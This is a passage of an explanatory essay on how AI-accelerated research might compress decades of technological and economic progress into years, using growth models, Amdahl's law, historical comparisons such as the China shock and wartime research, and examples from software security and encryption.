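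The 5% is only an illustration, and Amodei's virtual biologist would do much more than read papers. But Blekhman also cites a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its experiments approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

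Suppose a project waits 15 months for a grant and then takes three years. If AI halves the working time, the whole project goes 1.5 times as fast. If the funder also decides within four weeks, as Blekhman proposes, it goes 2.7 times as fast. Laboratories usually have other work to do while they wait, so the slow decision reduces their output less than this suggests. But it still delays each new idea and every later project that builds on it.

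Peer review probably matters less for speed. According to futureecon and Iyer, it takes more than 100 days on average, which is about 2% of the 13 years in the drug example, and scientists can publish a draft before it is finished. Quality is the bigger worry, because AI makes papers easier to write while the supply of qualified reviewers grows slowly. Futureecon and Iyer explain that overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages authors to submit weak papers in the hope that they will be accepted by mistake, and these add to the reviewers' load. Anthropic's engineers had the same kind of problem with code review.

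Blekhman still expects AI to transform science eventually, once institutions change how they work. Some of those changes need only a decision by a funder or a university, so the delays could shrink quickly, though they may not.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research might not produce an AI that is much better at biology or office work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so that research can accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

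Call narrow capability $C_1$, broad capability $C_2$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$, with $\dot A$ for its improvement per year. Broad capability accelerates by itself only if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\ln \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\ln A} > 1.$$

The first term measures how past progress affects the flow of new improvements, and the second measures the feedback through narrow capability. If these two add up to more than 1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. The last term measures whether broad capability becomes more or less responsive to algorithms as they improve. If the first two terms add up to 1.1 and the last is −0.3, AI research speeds up because 1.1 is above 1, but growth in broad capability slows down because the total, 0.8, is below 1.

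Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples once a year and each tripling adds 7 points to a measure of broad capability. Research then accelerates until efficiency triples three times a year, but each tripling now adds only 2 points. Broad capability then rises by 6 points a year instead of 7, even though algorithms are improving three times as fast.

This could happen if AI researchers can generate unlimited practice problems in coding, where a computer checks the answers, but must collect data slowly for everything else. However, skills that help with algorithms also help with software and much of mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn, which would help everywhere. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so we can't tell from its estimate how much of the acceleration is broad.

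### How much growth comes from research

Even broad gains in science might do less for the economy than AI leaders expect. Epoch AI cites official estimates that research funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Public research added about as much, by another estimate. Output per hour grew 1.9% a year, so all formal research explains about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more machines, buildings and software, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

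Although research contributes about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, a large speedup can matter a lot. If research contributed ten times as much, 4 percentage points a year instead of 0.4, output per hour would grow 5.5% a year. After ten years it would be 71% higher, compared with 21% at the old rate. If research's contribution only doubled, output per hour would be 26% higher after ten years. Neither calculation allows for the years that discoveries take to reach the market.

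The one-fifth figure also leaves out some of the effect of research, since companies buy new machines partly because someone has invented better ones. In a standard growth model with the labour weight of 0.6 that Epoch AI uses, each 1% gain in productivity raises output per worker by about 1.7% once companies have invested more in response. That would lift the share due to research to about 35%. Estimates of this share depend heavily on how economists do the accounting. Fernald and Jones arrived at more than three quarters for research and education together, over a different period and with a model that credits new ideas with much more of the growth.

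Epoch AI expects most of the gains from AI to come from its doing ordinary work, with economic growth perhaps ten times faster than today or more. Research jobs may even be among the later ones that AI automates. Epoch AI judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require abstract reasoning alone. That count doesn't show how much working time each task takes, and AI has since become much better at using computers, but handling tissue samples still requires physical work.

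Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecasts modest effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI will raise total productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He calculates this by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably affect in that time (4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%).

The multiplication works for small changes, but both inputs come from studies of early language models. If AI instead halved the cost of 40% of tasks, the same formula would give 20%. Acemoglu's figure also leaves out new scientific discoveries, so it doesn't test Amodei's forecast. Here it mainly shows that an impressive AI adds little to output as long as companies use it profitably for only a few tasks.

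### Slow adoption and short paths

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and predict that it will spread through the economy over decades. Cotra describes one reason for the slow spread in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to see failures in the real world before they can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to use products that are still being tested.

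Companies' own reports fit this account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Blekhman compares this with the computers of the 1980s, whose benefits took more than a decade to show up in productivity statistics because companies first had to reorganise their work.

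The survey mostly covers years when AI could do much less than it can in late 2026, and executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that has surprised the experts. AI agents can also work with the programs and documents an office already has, so they may require less rebuilding than those computers did. But even with better models, a hospital or a bank still has to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

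Some fields have much shorter paths from result to use. A software company can deliver an improvement to every customer overnight, and a mathematician can build on a theorem as soon as Lean has checked it. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to appear first in such fields, where a computer can test the answer. They think it might also bring new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind.

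These fields may add little to measured output at first. Free and unlimited software would raise US output by only about 2%, according to the calculation from Jones's work. But GDP is a poor guide to disruption, because so much else depends on working software. Project Glasswing showed that AI can find security flaws faster than people can patch them. An attacker with a similar model can exploit a flaw the day it is found, while a hospital may need months to update its machines.

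## Whether decades of change in a few years is disruptive without unbounded growth

Disruption here means change that arrives faster than workers, firms, laws and defences can adjust, so the same technology can disrupt one country but not another that adapts sooner. Disruption isn't necessarily bad. A cure for a common cancer could leave pension funds short of money for years because people would live longer than the funds had planned for, but almost everyone would still want the cure.

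Explosive growth refers to economic output, while an intelligence explosion refers only to AI capabilities. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years.

Disruption and fast growth can each happen without the other. COVID-19 disrupted nearly every country in 2020 while world output shrank by about 3%. In Guyana, a small country, output grew by more than 60% in 2022, mostly because of offshore oil, which affected the national accounts far more than it affected most people's working lives.

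Explosive growth doesn't need an intelligence explosion either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can copy themselves in two years. If three quarters of them are always building more factories, their number multiplies by 1.75 every two years, or grows about 32% a year, even if the AI that runs them never improves. Conversely, an intelligence explosion might do little for output if the new capabilities were narrow, or if political and regulatory limits slowed deployment, as Cunningham and colleagues think they could.

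### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from three premises: that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade, that human decision-making won't speed up to match, and that some of the resulting problems can't wait for a superintelligence to solve them.

They support the first premise with an estimate of how fast AI's research effort is growing. As of early 2025, bigger training runs and better algorithms were together making training about ten times as effective each year, and the compute for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If all of this growth went into running more AI researchers of the same ability, their number would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

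They then ask how much research effort a century in a decade would take. They use the Jones model with some losses from parallel work ($\lambda = 0.75$). An immediate jump of about 21.5 times makes technology advance ten times as fast, and growth of 40% a year keeps it there as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, effort has to rise by a factor of

$$10^{1/0.75} \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620.$$

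In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Because this increase is so large, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

Their decade begins when AI can do almost all the thinking in research, so people no longer limit research as they do in a human-bounded loop. By the compression formula, fitting a century of ordinary US productivity growth into ten years requires a one-step boost of about 135 times. If people still had to do even 1% of the original work, Amdahl's law would cap the boost at 100 times. A tenfold boost gives about 43 years of progress in ten years. Research that depends on people therefore supports a weaker version of the first premise, in which a decade brings a few decades of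 progress.

Even the full century needn't bring explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, which multiplies them by 2.7 in total. If people received all of that benefit within ten years, incomes would grow by about 10% a year, a third of the explosive threshold. New technology takes time to spread, so actual growth would probably be slower. (They do expect much faster growth later, once robots can replace most manual labour.)

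To illustrate the second premise, they replay the past century at ten times its actual speed, starting in 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

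If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, only the dates would change. The disruption comes from technology speeding up while people don't. They would have as little time to respond as if the century's technology had arrived on its actual dates but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

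The replay illustrates the premise but isn't evidence for it, because technology also affects how fast people can decide. In 1962 the US government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct line the following year, which gave leaders more time to think during a crisis.

The third premise concerns problems such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, and rulers whose automated armies would never refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these can't all be left to an AI far more capable than people, even one that shares human aims, because some will arise before such an AI exists, including attempts to seize power with less advanced systems. Some solutions also become unavailable later. The US and China might each agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, preferring a guaranteed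 fifth to a one-in-five chance of all of them, but a country that has already won has no reason to sign such an agreement. New treaties take years to negotiate, and most politicians in office when the AI arrives will have been elected before it.

While people still limit AI research, there may be no superintelligence to manage the problems that rapid change causes, so people have to manage them at their own speed. But the problems should also be milder. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about claims on other star systems, which are probably well beyond a few decades of ordinary progress.

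### How far behind an institution falls

A simple model shows how compression affects institutions that adjust slowly. Suppose an institution needs $L$ years to adjust to a change, and each calendar year brings $c$ years of progress at the old pace. By the time it has adjusted, technology has moved on by

$$G = c \times L$$

years of old-pace progress. A profession that needs ten years to change its training and licensing is normally ten years out of date. At a compression of five, it is fifty years out of date, like a hospital in 2026 whose doctors trained for the medicine of 1976, before hospitals had MRI scanners. To stay only ten years behind, the profession would have to adjust in two.

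A compression of five is near the most that a tenfold gain for researchers could bring to the wider economy. That gain would bring 28 years of productivity growth in five calendar years if experiments and equipment also increased tenfold, but only 14 years' worth if they didn't, a compression of just under three. Even then, the profession would be almost thirty years out of date.

The faster pace may also be temporary. Suppose compression rises to five for two years and then returns to one. With a ten-year lag, the profession would be 18 years behind at the end of the burst, because it would still have to absorb ten years of progress from the burst and eight from before it. It would stay 18 years behind for another eight years and return to its usual ten only twelve years after the burst began. If the burst lasted five years, the profession would fall 30 years behind and return to its usual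 lag fifteen years after the burst began.

Some institutions have a limited capacity instead of a fixed delay. A regulator that can settle 20 cases a year keeps up when 15 arrive. If that number doubles to 30, the backlog grows by 10 cases a year for as long as the faster pace lasts. Disruption can therefore begin suddenly even if technology speeds up smoothly.

The model leaves out a lot, including that much progress needs no new rules. A law against fraud, for example, applies to whatever tool a fraudster uses. Some years of progress also demand far more adjustment than others. A self-driving system raises questions about insurance, liability and drivers' jobs that a better car battery does not.

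Progress can be disruptive even if some fields don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields such as particle physics wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress is an average. If fields depend on one another, as in Jones's account of weak links, slow ones could hold back the total more than this suggests. But a single fast field can still cause disruption. Even if medicine, construction and energy supply advance at the old pace, a society can face cyberattacks that its defences weren't designed for.

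### Three historical comparisons

China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1980 to 2010. At that rate, output grows about 17-fold in 30 years, which would take 97 years at a more ordinary 3%. The share of people living in cities rose from about a fifth to half. State-owned firms laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, and air pollution became severe. But hundreds of millions of people also escaped extreme poverty. Growth far below 30% a year can therefore transform a society within one working life while the society keeps functioning and gains enormously.

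China was largely catching up, however. It could import existing machines and study how other countries regulated banks, cars and medicines. Governments facing new kinds of AI will have fewer examples to copy. China's growth also depended on building roads, factories and housing, which gave people some warning, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of users in a day.

The same growth also disrupted parts of the United States. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from about 2% in 1991 to 19% in 2013. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was under 2% of all US jobs, but the losses were heavily concentrated in towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing.

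Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that workers mostly hadn't moved to other jobs or other towns, as standard theory had predicted they would. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, yet the most exposed areas still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. In terms of the lag model, some local economies need well over ten years to adjust, even to a shock that has stopped growing. US output grew at unremarkable rates outside the financial crisis, so these local effects would have been missed by looking only at national growth.

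AI could affect workers differently. It threatens particular tasks in offices all over the country instead of particular factories, so fewer towns may lose most of their employers at once. Many of the affected workers have degrees and can change jobs more easily than a fifty-year-old furniture maker. But if AI affects many occupations at once, there may also be fewer of the jobs that displaced workers would normally move to.

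Research in the Second World War is closer to what happens inside an AI company. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later. American factories made about 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943 and 6.8 trillion in 1945, more than 300 times as much. People did all of this at human speed, while governments chose a few goals and paid whatever they cost. US output grew by 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943. That is extraordinary but short of the explosive threshold, and much of the growth came from putting idle workers and factories back to work after the Depression.

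The war years also show that institutions can adjust very fast when a government makes it a priority. For example, firms that had made cars were soon making aircraft. Rules for nuclear weapons came much more slowly. The treaty that limits their spread took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

The war is less useful as a model for faster research in general. It moved scientists from other subjects to a few urgent ones, so part of the gain was offset by slower progress elsewhere. Vannevar Bush, who led the US research effort, warned in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that the country had neglected basic science and failed to train enough new scientists. AI labour could in principle speed up many fields without taking people away from others. The public also accepted rationing and secrecy because of the war, and a government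 could hardly count on that in peacetime.

### Software flaws and old encryption

In computer security, one defence that adjusts slowly is fixing software flaws, because too few people are available to do it. The shortage became clear in 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. If the people who maintain the affected systems could together fix 100 a week, they would need nearly two years to clear the list, even if no new flaws were reported. Before AI, they may have kept up comfortably because finding such flaws took rare skill.

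The shortage may be temporary. A piece of software has a limited number of serious flaws, and each fix makes it safer. If defenders search for flaws before attackers do and patch them quickly, they could be better protected than before. But AI also writes far more new code than people used to, and new code brings new flaws, so the list of unfixed flaws may never get short.

The second example is encryption, which takes many years to replace. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects messages and payments. The US standards agency, NIST, began its public search for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. A draft plan from that year set 2035 as the deadline for retiring the vulnerable methods. Banks, governments and manufacturers have to find every place they use the old encryption, including in machines that nobody has updated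 for years.

Faster research is a particular problem here because attackers can store encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the risk as a simple inequality. Data is in danger if

$$\text{years it must stay secret} + \text{years to switch} > \text{years until a break}.$$

Doubling the pace of research can make a sensible plan fail, even without unbounded growth. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and the old encryption would be broken in 30 years at the old pace of research. The last records protected with the old encryption must stay secret until year 18, so they are safe. If research doubles its pace, the old encryption is broken in year 15, and those records become readable three years too early.

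### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how faster AI progress might affect society. They questioned 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events in general.

The first question was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The study measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using an older model's methods. To count as a threefold acceleration, effective compute had to grow as much within two years, before 2029, as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

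The two groups nearly agreed when they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts kept their estimate at about 20%, and the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. Success on day-long tasks with clear goals would have given them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The study covered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can, which would transform energy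 use. Superforecasters were less sure of that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

The medians are only suggestive, because they come from 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by factors of a thousand or more. The four events are also much more extreme than disruption as defined here. If world energy use doubled in a year, growth would be far beyond the explosive threshold, and the loss of two million jobs to Chinese imports would not have counted as any of the four events. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to cause a great deal of disruption and still give each event a probability of less than half a percent.

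GPT-5 was new when the study came out. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026. That assessment covers one company, uses a different measure and compares against a later period, so it doesn't show that the world is two thirds of the way to the study's threshold. The last two-year window that ends before 2029 starts in January 2027, so the faster pace would have to arrive soon.

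Salvaggio describes a study that also provides some evidence on month-long research projects. In the summer of 2026, AI models received the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The models had to design and run their own research, which the human researchers graded. The models could build the necessary software, but they chose poor hypotheses and continued with approaches that had clearly failed. Models have improved since then, but at that point the condition on which the two groups had nearly agreed was still some way from being met.

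### How adaptation could keep up

The lag model assumes that institutions adjust at their old speed, but they can use AI too. If AI makes adjustment $a$ times as fast, the gap becomes

$$G = \frac{c \times L}{a},$$

and an institution that speeds up as much as technology does falls no further behind than before.

There are signs of this in software. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If AI can do the same for the flaws it finds in other people's software, patching may catch up. But Anthropic could test and install the changes itself because the systems were its own. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to check each proposed fix, and then every user has to install it.

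MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could also help people make decisions by forecasting the effects of policies, checking politicians' claims and finding agreements that both sides of a dispute would accept. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. When they wrote, British and American officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models, but a government could remove that obstacle much faster than it could reform a legislature.

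Amdahl's law also applies to adaptation. Suppose a ten-year reform consists of four years of analysis, drafting and technical work, and six years of consultation, voting, court cases and retraining. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the reform takes 6.4 years. If five years of change are compressed into one, the institution ends up 32 years' worth of change behind instead of 50. Humans may do a larger share of the work in politics than in research, because people want to take part in decisions about their own lives, even when an AI could reach the same decision sooner.

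Governments can shorten the wait by doing some of the work early. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. Legislators could attach measures to the trigger that take effect when it is met, without further debate. This works only for problems someone has foreseen, but that covers most of the problems in this section.

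A capped boost to research also gives societies a chance to recover. Progress slows as the easier ideas run out, so institutions can then catch up, which they couldn't do if it kept accelerating. How much this helps depends on the harm done in the meantime. Patching a program after an attack doesn't make stolen medical records secret again. The towns that lost their factories had not recovered after nearly a decade without further shocks, and a recovery after twelve years comes too late for someone who loses a job at 55.

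Many people would still choose faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would be harder to manage than slow progress, not that it would be worse. They note that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war. Delay also does harm, since many patients die waiting for a treatment that arrives ten years late. China's growth was disruptive and also made most Chinese people far better off.

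Whether people welcome fast change depends a good deal on who gains from it. American shoppers saved money on Chinese imports, but little of the gain reached the towns that lost the factories. An economy that grew by 10% a year because of AI would have far more to share with the people it displaced. It would still need taxes and benefits to share those gains, and if legislators started designing them only after the jobs had gone, the help would arrive years late.
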